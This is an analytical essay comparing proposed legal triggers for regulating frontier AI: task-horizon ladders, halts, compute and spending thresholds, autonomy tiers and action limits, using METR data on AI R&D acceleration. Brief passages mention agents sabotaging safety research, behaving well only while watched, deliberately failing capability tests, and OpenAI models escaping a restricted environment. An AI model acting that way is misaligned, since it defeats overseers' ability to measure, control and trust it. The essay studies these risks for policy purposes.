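Anthropic's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the company's July 2026 policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI automation, as opposed to more compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

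The best evidence on whether Anthropic has crossed the line is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's researchers studied performance data for released and unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

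METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. But the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. METR also warned that the speed-up might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade.

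Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, that material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up.

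A threshold of exactly twofold is hard to apply when the estimates fall close to it. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected of future models than on what it had observed in current ones.

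Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' output. Cotra treats progress as training compute multiplied by better algorithms. If each normally contributes half of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double, though she allows for a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of labour, and speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

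All this happened while the best public models had horizons of around a week, though companies' internal models may well have had longer ones. If a halt is meant to come before AI starts to speed up AI research, a horizon of two months is too late, and so is one month. A defender of the two-month line can reply that a speed-up isn't the same as autonomy. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life". A halt at two months might still come before that step. But METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the eleven months could turn out to be fewer.

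### Other designs for a halt

Clymer and colleagues propose two thresholds that don't use task horizons. The thresholds came out of a two-day workshop with 20 experts, including researchers from Chinese universities and laboratories.

- **Most research is automated.** A company reaches this point when giving up AI agents would cost it more research productivity than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.
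- **Agents can improve rapidly to catastrophic abilities.** The paper has in mind a system that could, within about a year, improve itself or another system enough to kill tens of millions of people. It would need only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills, and less than a hundred times the compute that a leading developer uses for training.

By the first threshold, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing compute. By the second, they should be reporting catastrophic risks to their governments and have security strong enough to stop theft by well-resourced attackers. Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so passing either one would not make a developer stop. A labour speed-up of more than about twofold would be enough to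 pass the first, so if Cotra is even roughly right, Anthropic has already passed it.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed in 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Because no numerical threshold triggers the pause, the treaty is better at handling a system that is dangerous in some unexpected way, but a company that insists its system is safe can dispute a pause more easily.

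The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, would stop far sooner. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Both limits were below the frontier when MIRI proposed them, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing AI systems.

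MIRI chose compute partly because inspectors can verify it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, so the coalition would locate them, track new ones and prohibit clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors can't measure a model's task horizon before the model exists. A limit on compute weakens over time, though, because better algorithms make a model of any given size more capable every year. The draft therefore also restricts research into those algorithms, which is much more intrusive than anything on the ladder's lower rungs.

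Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would also give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and some governments might abuse the monitoring. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative is a real chance of extinction, and a reader who thinks that chance is very low has little reason to agree. The case for the two-month proposal depends less on that estimate, because someone unsure about extinction could still think it unwise to let AI research run itself before anyone knows how to supervise it.

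### An arbitrary line, and the race towards it

Nothing special happens at 334 hours, so critics could fairly ask why a company should halt there and not at 300 or 500. The exact number matters less than it seems because horizons are growing so fast. Doubling the threshold delays the halt by 3.6 months, and halving it brings the halt forward by the same amount. If the danger is real, having no threshold would be much worse than a shift of that size. The error in measuring a horizon can span several doublings, so it is a bigger problem than the choice of number.

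The case for stopping now is harder to answer. A commenter on the post argued that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause more restrictive and more difficult, and that nobody should trust companies or countries to stop later. A reply conceded that stopping now would be ideal, but called a future line more politically acceptable. That is plausible, since a line eleven months off requires nothing of anyone today. But this also means the promise is easy to make, and by next October the companies that reach the line will have more money and customers to lose.

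Whether a future line would also cause a race depends on whom it stops. If each developer must stop when its own system reaches the line, the leader gets there first and waits while its competitors catch up, so it gains little by hurrying. If the first crossing stops everybody, the leader keeps its lead for as long as the halt lasts, so every company has a strong reason to be in front when the halt begins. The first rule is therefore safer, although it leaves several companies with systems just below the line, each wanting to be ready when the halt ends.

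Companies already face this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the October filing to mean that the company would not slow frontier development on its own and would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's later training delay does show some willingness to slow down alone, though. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the whole industry to slow its pace.

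A halt in one country would help for only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The gap may be smaller now, since Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Companies that are catching up may slow down when they have nobody to follow, so a national halt would probably be useful for at least three to six months.

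### What stops

The post says only "halt", and OpenAI's framework says "halt further development". A statute would have to choose between release, internal use and training.

A halt has to cover at least internal use, not just release, because a company can automate its research with a model it never sells. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one jump in ability and no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's internal models.

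Halting a single model isn't enough either, because most of its compute would probably move to the company's other models, some of which might soon cross the line too. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models grew by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those figures imply that Astra had about a quarter of the compute beforehand and that the total fell by only 2%. The restriction still achieved its aim, which was to contain Astra.

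The table gives one version of the halt rung that takes account of this. No legislature or advocate has proposed it in this form.

| Activity | At the halt rung |
|---|---|
| Releasing the system that crossed the line | Stops |
| Using it inside the company | Stops, except for approved safety research in a sealed environment |
| Training | Stops for all of the developer's models above a compute limit, including further training of old ones |
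| Selling and using licensed systems below the line | Continues under the licence |
| Small experiments and work on security or monitoring | Continues |

The ban on training, like the licence to train, has to start about one doubling early, so a developer that must never have a 334-hour system should stop large training runs at 167 hours. A legislator who prefers this two-month line could therefore treat the month band as its safety margin. The illustrative ladder draws its line at 167 hours, so the same margin would stop training at about 84 hours, which the best systems could reach by March 2027.

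The halt would also have to cover significant scaffold changes, which can raise a frozen model's horizon without any training.

### What would end it

OpenAI's framework ends the halt when the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard, but it never defines those safeguards. The LessWrong post criticises that gap but has no exit condition of its own. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would last until researchers had solved the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The draft accepts that this could take decades.

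A fixed end date is simpler, and it guards against a temporary halt becoming permanent by neglect, because the legislature would have to vote again to continue it. But a company can wait for the date to pass without learning anything, which it couldn't do if the halt ended only when it produced evidence. The American pause on gain-of-function research ended only once officials had a review procedure to replace it. A halt on AI could specify its replacement at the start, such as a safety case for the frozen system that an independent panel has accepted. If no one produced one within a year, the legislature would automatically hold a vote.

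The table allows safety research on the system that crossed the line because someone has to be able to produce the evidence. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, so banning all use of the system might prolong the halt. The exception is also risky. Clymer and colleagues warn that agents with bad goals might sabotage this kind of work, and they advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so a company could do a lot of ordinary development under this exception.

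The restart may be the most dangerous part of a halt. At the current pace, a one-year halt would hold back about a tenfold increase in task horizons. During that year, developers would have bought better chips and accumulated ideas they had not been allowed to try at full scale. If the law lifted every limit on the same day, much of that increase could arrive in a single training run, and the gap between the old safety case and the new system would be larger than without the halt. A regulator could avoid this by raising the permitted horizon one doubling at a time, with a hold point at each step.

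## Ladders keyed to something other than task horizon

Every rung of the illustrative ladder depends on measuring task horizon, which METR couldn't do reliably above 16 hours for six months of 2026. Several rival proposals instead base duties on the kind of system, the number of steps it takes on its own, who makes the decisions, the computing power behind it, or the company that builds it. Most date from 2025 and were written to challenge the compute thresholds in existing law more than task horizons, but much of their reasoning also applies to task horizons.

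### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties. He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that software with all three could replace them wholesale.

- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can do many-step tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 does not.
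- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, and learns new ones well. GPT-4 qualifies. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, does not.
- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

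The number of strong properties determines the tier. The table follows Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

| Tier | Trigger | Duty before training | Duty before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case that national authorities approve |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | A safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level, plus independent audits, with approval wherever people can use the model |
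| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get the authority's approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, and proof of cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, alignment with human values and resistance to misuse |
| RT-4 | Also exceeds 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

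The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), published a month earlier, has the same five tiers but requires different evidence. It makes audits compulsory at RT-1. At RT-3 it requires formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, including that it will never resist being turned off. The institute expects AI to become good at writing code that comes with such proofs, which developers could deploy in place of neural networks that nobody can verify. For today's agents, which are neural networks, that requirement is close to a ban. Aguirre's safety case is slightly less restrictive for developers.

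These tiers are more lenient toward narrow systems, unlike a ladder keyed to task horizon. If a program could do a month of a chip designer's work and nothing else, the illustrative ladder would halt it at 167 hours. Under Aguirre's scheme, the program is strong in autonomy and intelligence but weak in generality, so it falls into RT-2 and the developer can sell it once the authorities approve. Developers would therefore have a reason to build what Aguirre calls Tool AI, powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties.

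However, each property is either strong or weak. The leading agents of late 2026 are arguably strong in all three, so they would all be in RT-3 whether their horizons were five hours or fifty, and the only step above RT-3 is the compute cap. Task horizons can still distinguish between systems that are strong in all three properties.

Aguirre proposes attaching liability to the same combination, so that building or running a highly general, capable and autonomous system would count as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm however careful they had been. Liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

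A developer would go back to ordinary fault-based liability if its system fitted one of these safe harbours:

- Its training and running compute are below a threshold at least ten times lower than the RT-4 caps.
- It is weak, roughly meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a small and fixed set of tasks.
- It is passive, meaning that it can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
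- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, or a risk analysis puts the expected harm at a negligible level.

For the compute harbour, credible estimates are enough. The others rest on a safety case that an agency or an accredited auditor has approved.

### Counting an agent's actions

Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, would limit how many actions an agent may take before a human steps in. Designers can leave out any action that is catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions are harmless individually and probably in short sequences, but nobody can be confident that a sequence of thousands, optimised by the agent, is safe. Osogami would allow sequences of *T* actions only after there is good evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are very safe.

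The step from *T* − 1 to *T* has a simple mathematical basis. Let *g(z)* be an unknown danger score for an action sequence *z*, where a score of zero or less is acceptable. Assume that the score can't change by more than the distance *d* between two sequences. Suppose that experience has shown a sequence *z*₀ to be safe with a margin ε to spare, so that *g(z₀)* ≤ −ε. Then for any *z* within a distance ε of *z*₀:

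g(z) ≤ g(z₀) + d(z, z₀) ≤ −ε + ε = 0

If distance means the difference in length and ε is 1, a safe record at *T* − 1 justifies trying *T* but not *T* + 1, because the inequality uses up the whole margin. Regulators would have to watch agents at length *T* for a while and find a new margin there before allowing another step.

The pace of the ladder depends almost entirely on how the law measures distance. If each trial lasts a month, going from 1,000 actions to 2,000 one at a time would take 1,000 months, or more than 83 years. If the law measured distance in doublings, one trial would be enough. This would closely resemble the restart after a halt in which a regulator raises the permitted horizon one doubling at a time, and would need the stronger assumption that doubling a sequence can't use up the safety margin. Osogami leaves governments to choose the measure with scientific advice, and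 intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

A company applying to deploy an agent might file a list of the actions the agent may take alone, the maximum number it may take in a row, and evidence that shorter sequences have been safe. The agent would count its actions and stop at the limit. It could then consult a human and continue under careful supervision. Osogami suggests counting only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software, and ignoring internal reasoning. When agents work together, regulators would count the whole network of their actions, though Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance.

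A task horizon measures what an agent could do, whereas Osogami's limit applies to what it actually does. The limit therefore covers any combination of model and scaffold, and developers can't avoid it by training with less compute. But the two measures can give very different results. A simple data-entry bot might take 10,000 harmless actions in a day, while a very capable agent could write a long program, run it and send out the result in three actions. Osogami responds that an agent is not ready for deployment if its permitted actions are too open-ended for anyone to check individually. "Run any program" would presumably fail that test, which would exclude many of today's coding agents.

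The reliance on experience is a bigger problem. Osogami himself warns that an agent might behave well until a certain date, or until its supervisors are not paying attention. A clean record at *T* − 1 is weak evidence of how such an agent will behave at *T*. Still, a low limit on actions would reduce the damage the agent could do before someone checked on it, which a capability test would not do if the agent had deliberately failed it.

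### Who is in charge of the agent

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels by how much control their users have lost. The level depends on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and how freely the agent can reach outside tools and websites. Interface wants courts to use the levels to decide who is liable when an agent does harm. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight and the user is mostly liable. Responsibility starts to move towards the developer at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, the agent acts with minimal human involvement and the developer bears more of the liability.

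The model is British law on self-driving vehicles. When a car is driving itself, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in charge from criminal liability for how it drives and makes the manufacturer or software developer responsible. Under a 2018 act covering civil claims, the insurer pays the victim promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident. Interface suggests similar insurance for agents, together with logs that would show who had control.

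Interface prefers autonomy to capability because risk also depends on where people deploy a system and how closely they supervise it. For example, a developer could lower its legal exposure by adding an approval step before payments, which would keep the agent at level 3 or 4. On a horizon ladder, that step would not lower its exposure because the agent's task horizon would stay the same.

This scheme also has drawbacks. Users might run very autonomous agents carelessly because someone else would pay for the damage, so Interface would keep them partly responsible for choosing and overseeing an agent. Interface concedes that nobody has a good way of measuring the levels, and that there was little evidence about the British law because self-driving cars were not yet on British roads. The main drawback is that liability applies after the harm is done. Expecting to pay for damage gives a developer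 a reason to be careful, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

China has also begun to sort agents by who makes the decisions. On 8 May 2026 three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued opinions on agents, which Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls guidelines. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, they cover any system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously, so they include an agent with a five-minute task horizon.

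Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the framework. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user always keeps the final say and the right to know what the agent is doing. Item 6 doesn't list which decisions belong in each group, so developers still have to work out whether an agent may delete a file or pay a bill.

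Item 11 grades agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide which uses to permit and can require filing, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the opinions rely on companies' own compliance assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent launched a voluntary convention on agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The convention covers security, user protection and faster deployment in industry.

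The Chinese approach follows from how officials and experts there see the risk. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as dangers of agents with high autonomy and extensive permissions, and also cited a government target for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated, because people can still limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or switch it off. Someone who believes that has little use for a capability threshold. The July break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against that belief, since OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to limit their access.

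China does impose firmer rules on particular uses. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, in which rules target one technology or risk at a time. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom features in their chatbots before separate measures on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July. So a trigger based on use can change products quickly when the rule is specific.

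### The argument over compute

Training compute remains the usual trigger in law, mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no task horizon to measure. Osogami cites a rule of thumb that training a language model takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives nearly 4 × 10^25 operations.

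The case against compute thresholds is that compute no longer tracks ability well. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which improved its answers by using more computing power when responding to a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill. A fixed threshold therefore misses some dangerous systems now and, as computing gets cheaper, will include many harmless ones later.

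Counting compute is also harder than it used to be. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a failed run that it had to restart. They also ask what happens if a model above the threshold discovers a better design and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could choose the accounting that kept them below the threshold.

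Keep the Future Human proposes tracing every computation that could have changed the model's output and adding them up. The total for a model trained on a larger model's outputs includes the larger model's training, which closes the loophole for small models copied from big ones. Trials that a person examined and discarded don't count, and the tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. The rule could work badly once AI does much of the research. If one model writes the training code for the next and nobody changes the code much, the new model's total may include all of the old one's compute, and the total would grow with each generation regardless of ability.

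Regulators could count the compute a system uses while it runs, but Osogami doubts this would work for advanced agents. If an agent can store its results for another to pick up later, it is unclear where one run ends, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use. Many people can also run copies of one agent in parallel without knowing about each other, and each copy adds to the chance that one will find a dangerous shortcut.

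### Regulating the company

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making the developer, rather than the model, the main trigger for regulation. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American companies produce frontier systems. They are unsure how strict the duties should be and say they might disagree somewhat on the answer. This trigger could support anything from disclosure to the constant oversight that nuclear plants face.

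Ball and Ramakrishnan offer finance as a precedent because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Some of an AI developer's worst risks don't come from any single model. Someone could steal a secret training method, an insider could sabotage the monitoring software, or two models could be dangerous only in combination.

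A company-based rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in all its systems, including unreleased ones. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to greatly increase ability or create a substantial risk of severe harm. The same rule would apply whether the decision involved a new model, an update or a better scaffold.

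Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that no one had found a better model-based trigger than compute. Task horizon is an obvious candidate, since it picks up improvements like o1's. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a law triggered by a dangerous ability gives developers a perverse incentive not to look for it. A developer that needs a licence at 40 hours has little reason to find the scaffold that would take its agent from 35 hours to 45. A company already covered because of its spending gains nothing by avoiding the test, at least if its duties don't rise with the result.

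A company might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating linked companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. Developers that spend less than the threshold are a harder problem. If models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, the dangerous developers might be small, numerous or anonymous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They favor spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, and they worry that strict limits on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

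### One coding assistant, seven ladders

An example with invented figures shows the differences. Suppose a developer that spends $3 billion a year on AI research trains a general-purpose model using 5 × 10^25 operations, and the model has a 40-hour horizon. The developer sells it only as a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests in a sandbox. A programmer reviews its work after every 15 actions and approves anything that goes into live software. The last column shows what would happen if the developer removed the reviews and let the assistant work alone overnight.

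| Ladder | Supervised assistant | Reviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative horizon ladder | Notice, safety tests and a licence | The developer needs approval to relax the licence conditions |
| Aguirre's tiers | RT-3: approved plan before training, full safety case before sale | No change of tier |
| Osogami's action limit | Filing of permitted actions, the 15-action limit and safety evidence | Not allowed until there is evidence for longer sequences |
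| Interface's levels | The user bears most of the liability for careless use | Liability shifts towards the developer |
| China's opinions | Self-assessment and reporting, if regulators treat coding as office work | The same duties, but the user must have authorised the wider role |
| Training compute | Notification and evaluation in the EU; below California's 10^26 line | No new threshold crossed |
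| Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger | Regular disclosure covering the whole company | An extra disclosure if the change adds substantial risk |

Aguirre's tiers and the horizon ladder are the strictest, and neither gives the developer much credit for supervision. Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes anything that someone could easily make the system do. The Future of Life Institute version leaves out that part, so the developer could argue that the assistant, as sold, is strong in only two properties and belongs in RT-2. Aguirre's liability rule could be more lenient. If its compute safe harbour were set at the maximum of 10^26 operations, the model would qualify, and the developer would owe only ordinary liability for a system that needed RT-3 approval.

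Osogami's limit and Interface's levels burden the supervised product much less and respond as soon as supervision ends. But they assume that reviewers actually check the work. A programmer who approves 50 batches a day without reading them has handed over control, and the 15-action limit would not detect this.

Supervision should probably reduce some duties and leave others alone. The programmer's approvals make the assistant less likely to damage a customer's software, which is a good reason to relax the sign-off rules and let the product reach the market sooner. But they don't protect the weights. A thief who copied the model would have a system with a 40-hour horizon and no supervisor, and so would the developer's own research staff if they ran it without the reviews. Weight security and the rules for internal use should therefore depend on capability, while the conditions of sale could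 depend on how customers use the product.

### Combining triggers

A law could combine several triggers, and its errors would depend on whether a system has to meet one of them or all of them. Suppose two triggers each miss 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly catch 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If either trigger is enough, the law misses 4% of the dangerous systems and catches 19% of the harmless ones. If both are required, it misses 36% of the dangerous systems and catches 1% of the harmless ones. Real errors would overlap, since a small team that cheaply copied a larger model could fall below both a compute threshold and a spending threshold.

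Either trigger should be enough for a notice, because a mistaken notice does little harm. Requiring both for a licence or a halt would let a developer escape by avoiding only one. The main duties in California's SB 53 require both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, so the company in the example would escape them however much it earned.

Another option is to combine all the factors into one grade. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted risks into five levels by use, level of intelligence and scale. A single grade is easy to communicate, but if officials average the factors, a system with a dangerous ability could get a low grade because its use is harmless. Letting the worst factor set the grade would avoid that, but it would put many ordinary products near the top.

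It seems better to use each trigger for the duties it suits. Spending would determine which companies must test their systems and report regularly, so that no developer could avoid these duties by declining to measure task horizon. Planned compute would trigger notice to the regulator before training. The measured horizon would determine how strict security and internal-use controls had to be, and the agent's permissions would determine the conditions of sale. A company below the spending threshold would still owe the horizon duties if its agent reached a 40-hour horizon, which matters for small firms that build powerful scaffolds on downloaded models.

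This combination would have caught the example at every stage, but it would be expensive. The regulator would need accountants to check spending, engineers to audit compute, evaluators to measure horizons and inspectors to see how customers use the agents. Companies could also dispute each definition. And a small developer that never tested its agent, spent little and used someone else's model would set off none of the triggers until an outsider measured its product or something went wrong.

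## Whether a measured horizon can decide a legal duty

Even in a law with several triggers, the measured horizon would determine how closely a developer must guard its model and how freely its staff may use it. Supporters of a horizon trigger rely on the growth trend, which changes little when analysts use a different method. Sceptics answer that a law applies to individual models, whose measured horizons can be wrong by a factor of two or more. Both are right about the data, but they disagree about how much precision a statute needs, which depends partly on how burdensome each duty is.

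### Two models that change rungs

METR's published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, so that some repeat and others drop out, and refitting the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. For Opus 4.5, the low end is in the hour band and the high end is in the workday band, so Anthropic might have owed either a one-page notice or a full set of safety tests. A main author of the original study wrote on METR's site that the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5.

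Based on the interval, there was about a 25% chance that the true horizon was eight hours or more. This rough estimate assumes that the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and that the upper half of the interval sets the curve's width.

METR's test had too few long tasks to rule out the high figures. In January 2026 METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals, but they soon widened again as models improved. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, is proportionally at least as wide as the original one for Opus 4.5. Cotra attributes this to the scarcity of very long tasks, and adds that the human completion times for those tasks are more often guesses.

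Opus 4.6 also falls into different bands depending on the success rate. METR first estimated its horizon at about 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. METR (2026) then lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in its regularisation (a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes). The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The model is in the workday band at 50% success and needs safety tests, but at 80% it barely reaches the hour band, where its developer owes a notice.

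The gap between the two figures follows from METR's fitted curve, in which an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Setting that probability to 0.8 gives:

1 + (t/h)^β = 1/0.8 = 1.25

(t/h)^β = 1/4

t₈₀ = h · 4^(−1/β)

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends only on *β*, the steepness of the curve. At a *β* of 0.86, typical in METR's 2025 data, the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was 14.5 times as long, which implies a *β* of about 0.52. With a curve that flat, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of under three hours. It would need a licence under the rule that uses the 50% horizon, but only a notice under the rule that uses the 80% horizon.

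A flat curve also makes the 50% horizon less certain. Suppose an agent's success rate on tasks near its horizon turns out to be 60% instead of 50%, and the rest of the curve shifts with it. The horizon then rises by 60% if *β* is 0.86, and more than doubles if the curve is flatter, with a *β* of 0.52.

### Which success rate to write into law

A law based on the 80% horizon could put lighter duties on the model with the better chance at long projects, even though the 80% figure sounds like the more cautious choice. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and METR warns that a model can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at hard tasks. For example, a model with the original Opus 4.6 figures is more than twice as likely to finish a month-long task as one with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.86 (22% against 9%). Yet its 80% horizon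 is only one hour, while the other model's is 2.4 hours.

Criminals can also tolerate failure. Someone trying to break into a network can run an agent five times and needs only one success. If every run were an independent coin toss, at least one of five attempts at a task on the agent's 50% horizon would succeed 97% of the time. Real runs are less independent. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, calculated that if runs were independent, about 60% of task-AI pairs would have had all successes or all failures, but they found that 83% did. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, where retrying doesn't help, and had mixed results on another third. If its runs on the mixed third were coin tosses, five attempts would raise its overall chance of success from a half to about two-thirds.

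The horizon alone can't show whether a model fails at random or can't do certain tasks at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes this its main point, after re-analysing METR's two public releases of run-level data (41,629 runs on 170 tasks and 24,008 runs on 228). Two agents that fail in these different ways can have the same curve, and only repeated runs of the same task tell them apart. The paper also cautions that the data don't verify its assumptions. A regulator could easily ask developers for the result of every run along with the horizon.

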